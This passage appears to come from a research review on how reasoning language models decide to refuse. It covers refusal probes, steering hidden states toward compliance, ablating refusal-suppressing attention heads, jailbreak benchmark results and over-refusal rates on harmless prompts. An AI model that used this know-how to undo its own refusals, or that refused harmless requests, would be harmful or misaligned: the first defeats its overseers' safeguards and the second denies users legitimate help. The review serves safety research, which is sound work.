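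The team fitted separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions from the start of the user's request to the end of the input. In all four models, prediction was weak over most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. This may be partly because the model gathers the information it needs for its next token at the last few positions.

### What the probe can read

The hidden state at the first token depends only on the prompt and that token. If five traces for the same prompt start with the same token, the hidden state there is identical in all five, so the probe makes the same prediction for each, even if three end in refusal and two in compliance. At best, the probe can estimate the probability of refusal at that point, $q_1$, but it can't predict which of these traces will refuse.

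Suppose that half of the prompts have a 90% chance of refusal and half have a 10% chance. A probe that read these odds perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 90%, close to what Ri and colleagues found. But one trace in ten would end in the less likely outcome, and that would have to be due to something written after the first token. The same scores could also arise if the prompt fixed every outcome and the probe read the model's state imperfectly, so the AUROC alone can't distinguish the two cases.

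The probe may also rely on the kind of prompt. GPT-OSS-20B refuses about 58% of the prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset, 43% from FalseReject and 3% from CoCoNot, three of the harmless test sets. Knowing only which of these sets a prompt came from would be enough to predict refusal with an AUROC of about 0.67. The control on the first word doesn't address this, because the word contains almost no information about the prompt. A stronger control would be a classifier that reads the prompt's text, like the small one that produces PreSafe's labels. If it predicted refusal as well as the probe does, the probe's success would show little more than that the model is more likely to refuse some prompts than others.

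Recognising danger is also different from deciding to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of medical language models, reports signs of safety concern while the model was still reading in 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it refused and in none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only once it began to answer. When the model complied with an unsafe request, the same concern was present but no refusal formed. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to treat every early safety signal as a decision. Ri and colleagues' probe is less open to this objection than most, because it was trained to predict the outcome and works even when all the prompts are harmful.

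Through the middle of the trace, the outcome becomes harder to read. The team measured how far apart the average hidden states of refusals and compliances are at position $t$, relative to the spread within each group:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the two averages, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W$ is the total variance within the groups. In every model, $J$ is high at the first token, falls through the body of the trace and rises again at the end. The team calls this shape the refusal valley.

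The valley could mean that the model reconsiders whether to refuse while it reasons, or only that its states vary more in the middle of a trace. At the first token, nearly all traces contain the same word, so the states differ mostly because of the prompt. Halfway through, one trace may be discussing the law while another drafts a plot, and that variety increases the denominator of $J$. If the average states for refusals and compliances stay 2 apart while the variance grows from 40 to 160, $J$ falls from 0.1 to 0.025.

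### Changing the early signal

Testing whether an early signal influences the outcome requires changing it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this for a different decision, whether to call an external tool. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe on the hidden state just before the trace predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks. They computed the average difference between states that preceded a tool call and states that didn't, and added a multiple of it to the model's hidden states. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, this flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the push was toward or away from a tool call. Adding a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task did not flip any decisions.

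The traces often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked the model to play a children's song when its only tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. After the change, it reasoned that the user might want the song and the tool was for volume, so the right action was to set the volume to 100.

This is good evidence that a trace can rationalise a choice that came from elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about when the choice happens, because the team applied the change both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the change could have taken effect at any point. The probe's reading before the trace also agreed with its reading at the end in a little over 80% of cases, so the trace may have changed the decision in some of the others. Ri and colleagues did not run this kind of experiment on their refusal signal, so they have shown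 only that it predicts refusal.

### How soon the answers agree

Their next experiment concerns the trace itself. For each prompt, a model wrote eight traces. The team cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. Let $q_{m,B}$ be the share of refusals among the answers that follow the first $B$ percent of trace $m$. The continuation variance is

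$$\text{CV}(B) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\,4\,q_{m,B}\,(1-q_{m,B})\,\big]$$

The factor of 4 sets the maximum at 1, which a prefix reaches when half of its answers are refusals. A refusal rate of 0.9 gives $4 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.36$, and a rate of 0 or 1 gives zero. If every answer were a coin flip, the expected value would be 0.875, because eight flips usually do not split evenly.

After 20% of the trace, the continuation variance was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as the prefix grew. One dissenting answer in eight gives a variance of 0.44, so the average would be 0.2 if a little under half of the prefixes had one dissenting answer and the rest had none.

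Ri and colleagues take this to mean that the trace completes its opening and rarely departs from it. But the measure covers only variation within traces, not between them. Suppose four of the eight traces for a prompt always lead to refusal and the other four always lead to compliance. The continuation variance is then zero, even though the prompt alone leaves the outcome at even odds and the first fifth of the trace determines it. In a 400-token trace, that fifth is 80 tokens, which is usually enough for the restatement and SafeKey's key sentence. A low continuation variance after 20% is therefore what one would expect if a sentence near the start of the trace decided the outcome.

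What happens after the cut also affects what the test measures. According to the team's appendix, these budgets cut the trace and force the model to answer immediately, without the reasoning that would have followed. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead let the model write the rest of its trace. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a study of questions with right and wrong answers, names these two quantities. The "commitment" at a given step is the probability that the answer is correct if the researcher stops the trace there and asks for it. The "verdict" is the probability that the answer will be correct if the model keeps reasoning to the end.

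The verdict and the commitment can differ a good deal before the trace ends. The verdict behaves like $q_t$, whose expected next value equals its present value. The commitment has no such constraint and can drift steadily in one direction during the reasoning. Ri and colleagues found such a drift when they varied the length of the trace. In three of the models, answers after longer prefixes tended to comply more, with harmful and harmless prompts alike, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point made little further difference. So even when eight immediate answers agree, an answer after more reasoning could sometimes differ. *Drop the Act* (2026), which also forces early answers, treats the steps after the right answer becomes available as redundant, and treats whether the earlier steps caused that answer as a separate question.

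Early agreement is not typical of every decision a reasoning model makes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked the probability of the action a model eventually took, and defined the settling point as the place after which this probability stays above 0.8. The median settling point was around the middle of the trace, after an average of six changes of preference. Agents may have more to work out, since most of the sentences before the settling point describe the situation. Deciding whether a request is acceptable may be simpler, or the models may have less practice at reasoning about it.

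Ri and colleagues tested only open models of moderate size. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) provides some evidence about larger ones. It compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off. The rate of open refusals changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Reasoning changed how Qwen3-32B refused. Refusals without a reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and refusals on ethical grounds rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. A stable overall rate can hide opposite changes on individual prompts, so this is weaker evidence than resampling would give.

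### Sentences that change direction

In a reasoning trace, a model may raise the concern that a request is illegal, then suggest that the user could be writing a novel, then return to the concern. Ri and colleagues tested whether these shifts affect the answer. They took 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts and had each model write four traces per prompt. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral, and the study used the majority label. All three agreed on 64.4% of the sentences in a sample and gave three different labels to 1.3%.

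A stance change occurs when sentences that lean one way give way to sentences that lean the other. The team cut the trace at the last sentence of the old stance and again at the last sentence of the new one, and sampled 100 final answers from each cut. If $q_{\text{pre}}$ and $q_{\text{post}}$ are the refusal rates at the two cuts, the effect is

$$\Delta = s\,(q_{\text{post}} - q_{\text{pre}})$$

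where $s$ is $+1$ for a turn towards refusal and $-1$ for a turn towards compliance. If a remark about a novel lowers the refusal rate from 0.9 to 0.6, then $\Delta = -1 \times (0.6 - 0.9) = 0.3$, and the positive sign means that the answers moved the way the text did.

Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a stance change at all. Between 71% and 92% of the changes, depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on the answers, and the team calls these "performative". About three quarters of the changes (72.8% to 76.6%) came when the outcome was already locked, meaning all but certain. The averages per trace differ considerably between the models:

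| Model | Stance changes per trace | Significant changes per trace | Share significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

Since no more than 34% of traces contain a change, the Olmo traces that do must average at least four changes each. GPT-OSS-20B changes course least, but its changes matter most often. Its training in deliberative alignment may explain this, though the table can't show that.

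Of the changes that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction a reader would expect from the text.

Some changes counted as performative may have had effects too small for the test to detect. With 100 answers at each cut, an ordinary test would detect a shift of about 14 points from even odds, but would often miss smaller ones. In any model, at most 27% of the changes came while the outcome was open rather than locked, and up to 29% of a model's changes were significant. If most of the significant changes came while the outcome was open, then between a third and nearly all of the changes that could have affected the outcome did so. On this reading, changes usually had no effect because the outcome was already settled.

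*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also found few reversals. It scored how harmful the traces and answers of four models were. Most traces stayed safe throughout, and when one became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. This is only a correlation, because the same prompt can produce both a harmful trace and a harmful answer.

### How an early signal fits with a decisive opening sentence

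Yamaguchi and colleagues could reverse the outcome in a distilled model by changing its opening sentence, which seems to conflict with the decision being readable at the first token. Much of the conflict arises because they selected prompts that had led to both refusal and compliance, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts. Both teams tested Qwen3-8B, and its average spread in the earlier study implies that at most about a quarter of the prompts could have passed that selection. A probe can do poorly on that quarter and still have a high AUROC overall if it does well on the rest.

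Both findings hold in the 8B distilled DeepSeek model. The opening sentence had large effects there, and it is one of five more models in which Ri and colleagues found the refusal valley. The early signal in that model indicates how likely it is to refuse each prompt, and when refusal and compliance are about equally likely, the opening sentence can change the outcome.

A prefix that the model would seldom write is little help in predicting how its ordinary traces turn out, but forcing the model to start with it can still show that the text affects the answer. When Ri and colleagues made Olmo-3-7B-Think begin every trace with a five-word reminder to think about safety, its compliance with harmful prompts fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, and its refusals of harmless ones rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* likewise finds that a brief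 reminder in the first few steps is enough to bring harmful reasoning back to safety.

Forced text can change outcomes even on prompts that a model otherwise always refuses. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that the 8B distilled model refused and pushed its hidden states towards compliance. The model complied with 39% of the requests when its original trace was held in place, 70% with no trace, and 94% when it wrote a new trace under the same push. When the team removed the push but kept the new traces, the model still complied with 48%. In a check of 50 responses, the judge that scored compliance mistook 16% of refusals for compliance, which is too small an error to explain these differences. In this model, refusal depends partly on the written trace and partly on the hidden states.

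Ri and colleagues describe the trace as largely "post-hoc rationalization", while Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that models don't make the decision solely before the trace begins. The second view must be right for prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with, because it starts all those traces from the same prompt. The number of such prompts depends on the model and the test set, and neither team measured it on the other's prompts. The most puzzling case is GPT-OSS-20B, which settled gradually in the resampling experiment but after 20% of the trace in this one. Selection could explain the gap, and so could the difference between immediate answers and answers after further reasoning. Running both procedures on the same prompts would distinguish these explanations.

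### Training a sentence when the outcome is already likely

SafeKey first justified its focus on the key sentence by showing that the sentence usually indicated the outcome, even in the untrained 8B model. In other models, a probe on the first token predicts the outcome about as well, before any such sentence exists. The comparison is loose because the models, prompts and measures differ, but it suggests that the key sentence should count as a point of decision only if it predicts the outcome better than the hidden state just before it. Fitting a probe with and without the key sentence's label would be a quick first check.

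The stance-change test doesn't settle the matter either, because it only examines changes of stance. If the first sentence with a stance in a trace expresses concern and the model then refuses, the stance never changes, so the test doesn't measure that sentence's effect. SafeKey's key sentence is usually of this kind. Ri and colleagues' results are about later changes of stance, so they are most relevant to methods that train a model to reconsider partway through, as Reasoning-to-Defend does with its tags.

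The locked cases show a risk for any method that trains a model to write a particular sentence. For example, a model set on complying with a prompt might refuse 4% of the time after a sentence voicing concern and 2% of the time after any other sentence. Training it to always voice concern, when it never did before, would then raise refusals by only two percentage points, and the model would learn to voice concern and answer anyway. To raise refusals further, the training also has to teach the model to act on the concern.

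A more selective method would train only on sentences that resampling has shown to change the answer, much as pivotal token search does for mathematics. This would take a lot of computation. A thousand traces from Qwen3-8B contain about 1,200 stance changes, and testing each with 100 answers on either side means generating 240,000 answers to find about 100 changes that affect the outcome. Ri and colleagues leave open how to train on such sentences, but they see promise in objectives that reward deliberation that affects the answer.

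## Refusal lost at the last or the first token of reasoning

Ri and colleagues studied changes of stance inside the reasoning trace, but two other studies found that models lose refusal at its start or end. Yin and colleagues found a refusal signal that lasts through the trace and disappears just before the answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues found a refusal signal that disappears at the first token the model writes. Both teams tested the 7B and 8B distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, so they offer different explanations for much the same failures.

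### The refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues trained a probe on last-layer hidden states at the last token before the answer begins. The positive examples were harmful prompts that the model refused, and the negative examples were harmless prompts that it answered. They then applied the probe at other positions in the traces. In many poorly aligned models, the refusal score for harmful prompts stays high through the reasoning and drops sharply over the last few tokens, which they call the refusal cliff. They conclude that the models recognise the harm and intend to refuse, but that something suppresses this intention at the end.

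The low score at the end is more reliable than the high score before it, because the team trained the probe at the end position. The high score is harder to interpret because the probe's two classes differ both in whether the model refused and in whether the prompt was harmful. A model that detects a harmful prompt but has no plan to refuse could still score high.

The training data may also contain only a narrow kind of refusal. Yin and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared in its first 32 tokens. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang and colleagues checked a similar phrase search against human labels on 50 responses from the 8B distilled model. The search produced no false positives but caught only 36% of the refusals. Yin and colleagues' positive examples are therefore probably real refusals, but mostly formulaic ones.

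Prefix resampling gives another reason to doubt that the score measures intention. On the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, the first sentence of the trace often determined whether the 8B model refused or complied. If the model would comply in nearly every continuation from that point but the probe's score is still high, the probe must be measuring something other than the chance of refusal. Running the probe and the resampling on the same traces would show how often this happens.

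The cliff is not a general feature of reasoning models. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found a movement in the opposite direction at the start of the answer in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. They read each hidden state $h$ as if it were the model's last one, and compared the scores $z$ that it would give to a set of refusal words $R$ and a set of compliance words $C$:

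$$E(h) = \log\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Each layer of a model updates the hidden state first through attention and then through a feed-forward block (MLP). The team measured how much each update changes $E$, and subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones. Summed over the layers, the feed-forward contribution was weak at 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace and jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer. The attention contribution had no comparable rise. A separate probe for harmfulness stayed above chance throughout, though it was weaker in the middle of the trace.

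Part of this pattern comes from scoring refusal by refusal words. A model rarely has reason to write "Sorry" in the middle of its reasoning, so its score there will be low even if it is heading for refusal. But the contrast at the start of the answer makes sense, because Qwen3-8B refuses nearly all plain harmful requests, while the distilled models answer many of them. The last tokens before the answer may be where a model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal or fails to.

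### Switching off attention heads

To find the cause of the cliff, Yin and colleagues looked for attention heads that push the model away from refusal, which they called refusal suppression heads. Setting the contributions of 10% of the heads to zero more than doubled the refusal score at the last token. For written responses, they switched off only 1% or 3%, because removing many heads can make the text collapse. At 3%, about 31 of the 8B model's 1,024 heads, attack success fell below 10% on JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak. Without intervention, the 7B and 8B models had attack success rates between 19.0% and 38.0% on these benchmarks.

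Switching off the heads is better evidence of cause than the probe, because it changes the proposed mechanism and the behaviour changes with it. However, Yin and colleagues report no run with the same number of randomly chosen heads switched off. They chose heads that lower refusal, so switching them off could also make the model refuse harmless requests, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. If the heads were off while the model wrote its trace, the trace would also have changed, and the drop in attack success might not come from the last tokens.

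Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that removing a head may damage unrelated abilities, since a head can serve several purposes, and that the rest of the network can partly compensate for its loss. They left the feed-forward blocks largely unexamined. Weng and colleagues found that changing attention in earlier layers shifts the evidence for refusal, and that restoring the original feed-forward updates in later layers removes much of this shift. The suppression heads may therefore work by changing the input to the feed-forward blocks.

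*Beyond a Single Direction* suggests that refusal depends on more than the model's state at the end of the reasoning trace. Yang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from hidden states at the marker that closes the trace. They then shifted the 8B model's states away from refusal along that direction, leaving the original trace unchanged. The model complied with 43 of 100 harmful requests that it had refused before. If only the state at the end mattered, the shift should have reversed more refusals, so the text of the trace seems to help maintain the rest.

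### Choosing training examples by the size of the drop

Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to select training data, in a method called Cliff-as-a-Judge. Let $I(x)$ be the highest refusal score that the probe gives during the trace for prompt $x$, and $I'(x)$ the score at the end. The misalignment score is the difference:

$$\text{MS}(x) = I(x) - I'(x)$$

A prompt whose score peaks at 0.95 and ends at 0.15 gets 0.80. A prompt whose score never rises above 0.30 can't get more than 0.30, however harmful the answer. The method therefore selects prompts where the model seems to detect the danger but answers anyway, and tends to leave out prompts whose harm the model never detects.

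The team started from about 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples and kept the 700 with the highest scores. They compared this with training on all the examples, with a keyword filter, and with a Llama Guard filter. They trained each model for one pass over its data with the ordinary SFT loss. The table gives attack success on the two safety benchmarks and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Each cell lists the 8B model first and the 7B model second.

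| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| Everything | about 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| Keyword filter | 21,566 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% | 40.8% / 43.4% |
| Llama Guard filter | 5,616 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| Cliff-as-a-Judge | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

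Averaged over the four safety results, attack success fell from 30.1% to 5.0% with the 700 examples and to 1.6% with the full dataset. The 700 examples, 1.7% of the data, gave about 88% of the reduction, but attacks still succeeded about three times as often as with the full dataset. Yin and colleagues call the safety of the two results comparable.

The comparison doesn't include a model trained on 700 randomly chosen examples. STAR-1 made models much safer with 1,000 examples, so a small set may work well however it is chosen. The smaller drop in MMLU-Pro score may also come from the size of the set. At the team's batch size of four, 700 examples give 175 updates, compared with about 10,000 for the full data, and a shorter run changes the model less.

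The comparison also includes no test on harmless requests. Prompts with a high misalignment score are mostly harmful by construction, and training only on harmful prompts made two of the STAR-1 team's models refuse too many harmless requests.

Cliff-as-a-Judge uses the cliff to choose which examples the model trains on. The loss covers the whole response as usual, with no extra weight on the end of the trace. The method's success shows at most that these prompts are useful to train on, and it would be compatible with the model deciding anywhere in the trace.

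### The collapse at the first token

Yang and colleagues compared the three distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families. To find which attention heads in a chat model produce refusals, they rewrote harmful prompts as nearly identical harmless ones, such as changing a tutorial on making a bomb into one on building a model. They traced which heads contributed most to the choice between "Sure" and "I" as the first word, and kept 200 of them. Switching these heads off changed the hidden states at each layer. The refusal vector $v_l$ points in the opposite direction to the change at layer $l$, which is the direction of the heads' normal effect.

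The team then projected the hidden states of both models onto these vectors, at each position $t$ and over all $L$ layers:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t}\cdot v_l$$

The vectors affect refusal in the distilled models. Pushing the 8B model along them lowered attack success on JailbreakBench from 45% to 21%, and pushing it the other way raised the rate to 75%. In the 7B model, the rate fell from 59% to 27% in the first case and rose to 87% in the second.

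On harmful prompts, the two kinds of model have partly similar scores while they read the prompt. At the first generated token, $t = 0$, the chat model's score stays high and the reasoning model's drops. The team calls this Onset Refusal Collapse. To measure it, they take the gap $G_t$ between the chat model's score and the reasoning model's, and calculate how much it grows from the last prompt token to the first generated one, relative to the average size of the four scores involved:

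$$R = \frac{G_0 - G_{-1}}{\tfrac14\left(|S^{\text{chat}}_{-1}|+|S^{\text{reas}}_{-1}|+|S^{\text{chat}}_{0}|+|S^{\text{reas}}_{0}|\right)}$$

Suppose the chat model scores 1.0 at both positions and the reasoning model goes from 0.8 to 0.2. The gap between the models grows by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8, and the average size of the four scores is 0.75, so $R$ is 0.6 / 0.75 = 80%. $R$ can't exceed 400%. Over 100 harmful prompts, the mean $R$ was 189% for the 8B model, 100% for the 14B model and 20% for the 7B model.

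In Chen and colleagues' StrongREJECT tests with reasoning on, the models with larger collapses were safer, the opposite of what one would expect if the collapse caused the unsafe answers. The 8B model was the safest of the three and the 7B model the least safe. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the 7B comparison is loose because DeepSeek built that model from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5. Still, the size of the collapse is evidently a poor guide to how unsafe a model is.

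The collapse may largely reflect the word the model has just written. Chat models often begin a refusal with "I". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds that, on questions about dangerous knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B begins the large majority of its refusals with this word, but almost none of its other answers. Reasoning models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright". Yang and colleagues derived their vectors from heads that favour "I" over "Sure", so the score should fall when a model writes "Okay", whether or not it later refuses.

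Two of the team's own results suggest that the collapse is partly a feature of how these models start to reason. The 8B model's score also drops at the first token on harmless prompts, although the 7B model's stays fairly stable, and the last layers favour "Okay" even in traces that end in refusal. The collapse therefore can't by itself explain why some traces end in harmful answers.

The team also used an attribution method to estimate how much each prompt token contributes to the choice between "Okay" and "Sorry". In the reasoning models, the strongest instruction or formatting token, such as "Write" or a line break, had on average 3.3 to 3.5 times the attribution of the strongest harmful word, compared with 1.9 to 2.2 times in the chat models. The reasoning models also ranked the first harmful word slightly higher among all tokens than the chat models did. The team takes this as evidence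 that reasoning models detect the harm, but that the instruction to produce something influences them more. Within the reasoning models, the ratio was 3.28 for prompts that ended in refusal and 3.50 for those that ended in harmful answers, so it explains the opening word better than whether the model refuses in the end.

### Forcing a different first token

To test for a causal effect, Yang and colleagues forced each trace to begin with a safety phrase of one to eight tokens, such as "Safety" or "Let's think about safety first." "Safety" alone cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. Longer phrases gave rates of 3.5% to 10.5% in the 8B model and 15.7% to 27.8% in the 7B model, and the rates did not fall steadily as phrases got longer.

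In another run, the team added the refusal vectors to the hidden states at the first token only, without writing a phrase. A small network set how strongly to add them by predicting the gap between the chat model's score and the reasoning model's. Attack success fell to 7.4% in the 8B model and 15.0% in the 7B model.

These interventions work in both models, which shows that a change at the first token can determine the outcome of many requests. It is less certain that the collapse normally causes the failures. The word "Safety" may simply remind the model to think about safety, and the team didn't try a neutral word, which would also have displaced "Okay". The added vectors are closer to the proposed mechanism, but a push towards refusal at a sensitive position could work even if the original failure came from somewhere else.

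With the eight-token phrase, the models refused many more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 5.2% to 22.4% for the 8B model and from 13.2% to 38.0% for the 7B model. The reminder that Ri and colleagues tested also raised refusals of harmless prompts. For adding vectors, the team reports results only on StrongREJECT.

### SafeToken

If one ordinary word helps, a learned token that corresponds to no word might help more and do less damage. Yang and colleagues added such a token, SafeToken, to the vocabulary and placed it at the end of every prompt, where the first word of the trace would otherwise go. They froze the model and trained only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, starting from the embedding of "Safety". They used ordinary SFT loss on 1,000 examples prepared as in STAR-1. For the 8B model, this means training 4,096 numbers instead of 8 billion, which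 takes minutes on one graphics card.

The table compares SafeToken with the eight-token phrase and with ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1. The first three result columns show attack success, and the last shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused.

| Model | Method | StrongREJECT | GCG | WildJailbreak | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B distilled | None | 37.3% | 62.0% | 50.8% | 5.2% |
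| | Safety phrase | 10.5% | 25.3% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| | STAR-1 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 7.8% | 25.2% |
| | SafeToken | 2.2% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| 7B distilled | None | 49.2% | 64.5% | 52.7% | 13.2% |
| | Safety phrase | 24.6% | 18.8% | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| | STAR-1 | 0.2% | 10.8% | 15.1% | 41.6% |
| | SafeToken | 4.8% | 16.0% | 24.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 5.8% | 43.5% | 39.8% | 1.6% |
| | Safety phrase | 0.3% | 11.0% | 18.4% | 6.0% |
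| | STAR-1 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 44.8% |
| | SafeToken | 0.0% | 8.3% | 16.4% | 11.2% |

SafeToken works best on the 8B model, where almost no plain harmful requests succeed and it refuses about half as many harmless prompts as the phrase or STAR-1. On the 7B model it is much safer than the phrase against plain harmful requests, but it refuses 37.2% of harmless prompts, nearly three times as many as the untrained model. On Qwen3-8B learning the token adds little, because the phrase does almost as well and refuses fewer harmless prompts.

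The effect on other abilities also varies. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 53.5% to 46.0% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 52.0% to 51.0% on the 7B model. The AIME score fell from 40.0% to 26.7% on the 8B model, a difference of four problems out of 30, and rose from 46.7% to 53.3% on the 7B model, a difference of two.

The best evidence that the token's position matters a great deal comes from a run in which the team trained the same kind of token at the start of the prompt, with the same data and settings. Attack success on StrongREJECT was then 41.9% for the 8B model and 64.9% for the 7B model, higher than with no token. But a token at the start may also be harder to train with settings chosen for one at the end.

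Adding SafeToken to models that already had safety training gave mixed results. With STAR-1, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak went from 15.1% to 12.0% on the 7B model, from 7.8% to 8.2% on the 8B model and from 5.5% to 4.9% on Qwen3-8B. Combining SafeToken with SafePath, which trains a model to open every trace with the safety phrase, raised the 8B model's rate from 0.8% to 11.3%. However, SafePath alone refused 74.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, so a full comparison would also need the combined model's refusal rate.

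### Jailbreaks that hide the harm

SafeToken is much weaker against jailbreaks. On the three models, 16% to 25% of WildJailbreak prompts still succeed, as do up to 25% of GCG attacks. Yang and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak often acts earlier, by changing whether the model judges the request to be harmful. SafeToken helps a model act on a danger it has already recognised, so it can do little when the model hasn't recognised one.

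They didn't test this, for example by measuring the refusal score or fitting a probe for harmfulness on successful jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues offer partial support. They scored how strongly attention signals that a prompt is harmful and how strongly the feed-forward blocks write refusal. Some jailbreaks were weak on both scores, which fits the explanation. Others kept stronger recognition but had weaker refusal writing than the harmful prompts that the models correctly refused, and a fix at the first token should in principle help with those. The restatements that Zhou and colleagues collected from successful jailbreaks also suggest a mixture of the two cases, since the model judged most of them unsafe when asked directly.

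A simpler explanation is that training one token can't change a model's behavior as much as training the whole model. STAR-1 fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of examples but changes every parameter, reached 7.8% on WildJailbreak for the 8B model, compared with 23.2% for SafeToken. Part of the difference comes from the STAR-1 model refusing more readily, as the XSTest results show.

### Where the training should act

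The two findings seem to conflict, because the signal stays high through the trace in one and is gone from the first token in the other. This is probably because the teams measured different things. Yin and colleagues trained their probe to separate refused harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it may mostly detect recognition of harm. The refusal vectors come from heads that make a chat model begin with "I", so they are closer to refusal itself. A model could recognise harm throughout its trace, as Weng and colleagues found in the Qwen models, without starting to refuse at either end. Measuring both scores on the same traces would test this.

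If the model loses its refusal at the end of the trace, a better sentence in the middle will do little. The model would learn to voice concern and answer anyway, as it would on a prompt whose outcome is already locked. The extra loss would need to go on the first tokens of the answer. Reasoning-to-Defend's distillation loss happens to do something like this, because it averages over the answer tokens and the trace tokens separately.

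If the failure happens at the first token and the model has already recognised the harm, a head that improves recognition from the prompt should add little. PreSafe's ablation, which covers a single model, fits this account. On plain requests, direct refusals alone produced most of the improvement. These refusals replace "Okay" at exactly the position where Yang and colleagues see the collapse. On WildJailbreak, where the disguise may prevent recognition, PreSafe's head produced most of the gain.

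Ordinary post-training also seems to act more on refusal than on recognizing harm. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with their instruction-trained versions. Harmfulness was already readable in the base models, and training didn't make it systematically easier to read. But the feed-forward blocks wrote more refusal for harmful prompts in all 18 pairs, and the median share of this writing in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Chen and colleagues found weight changes in PreSafe's deeper feed-forward layers and took them as a sign that the prompt states held more information about safety. The results from Weng and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have become better at turning information it already had into a refusal.

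## What other teams found when they retrained these methods

SafeKey, STAR-1 and Reasoning-to-Defend made models safer in tests by the teams that proposed them. If the training improved the models' judgement, the gains should carry over to other models, prompts and judges. Several groups have since retrained models with these methods, but most did so to get a baseline for their own method and had little reason to tune a rival's training carefully. Ri and colleagues propose no defence, so their retest is the most neutral.

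### STAR-1 and SafeKey on four reasoning models

Ri and colleagues trained the four models they had probed for early signs of refusal. They measured attack success on 2,500 harmful prompts and over-refusal on 2,885 harmless prompts that look suspicious. Four guardrail models labelled each answer, and the score was proportional to their labels, so an answer that three of them labelled a refusal counted as 0.25 of a compliant answer.

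The two error rates become easier to compare if refusal depends on a score and a cut-off. Suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. If $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$ are the refusal rates on the two kinds of prompt, the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{harm}}) - \Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{safe}})$$

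where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Moving the cut-off changes both refusal rates but leaves $d$ alone, while better judgement raises it. Untrained Qwen3-8B refuses 13.1% of the harmful prompts and 6.0% of the harmless ones, so $d = -1.12 + 1.55 = 0.43$. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published rates.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal | $d$ |
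|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| | STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 |
| | SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | None | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.36 |
| | STAR-1 | 35.8% | 45.3% | 0.48 |
| | SafeKey | 52.7% | 33.5% | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.76 |
| | STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 0.47 |
| | SafeKey | 71.0% | 19.4% | 0.31 |

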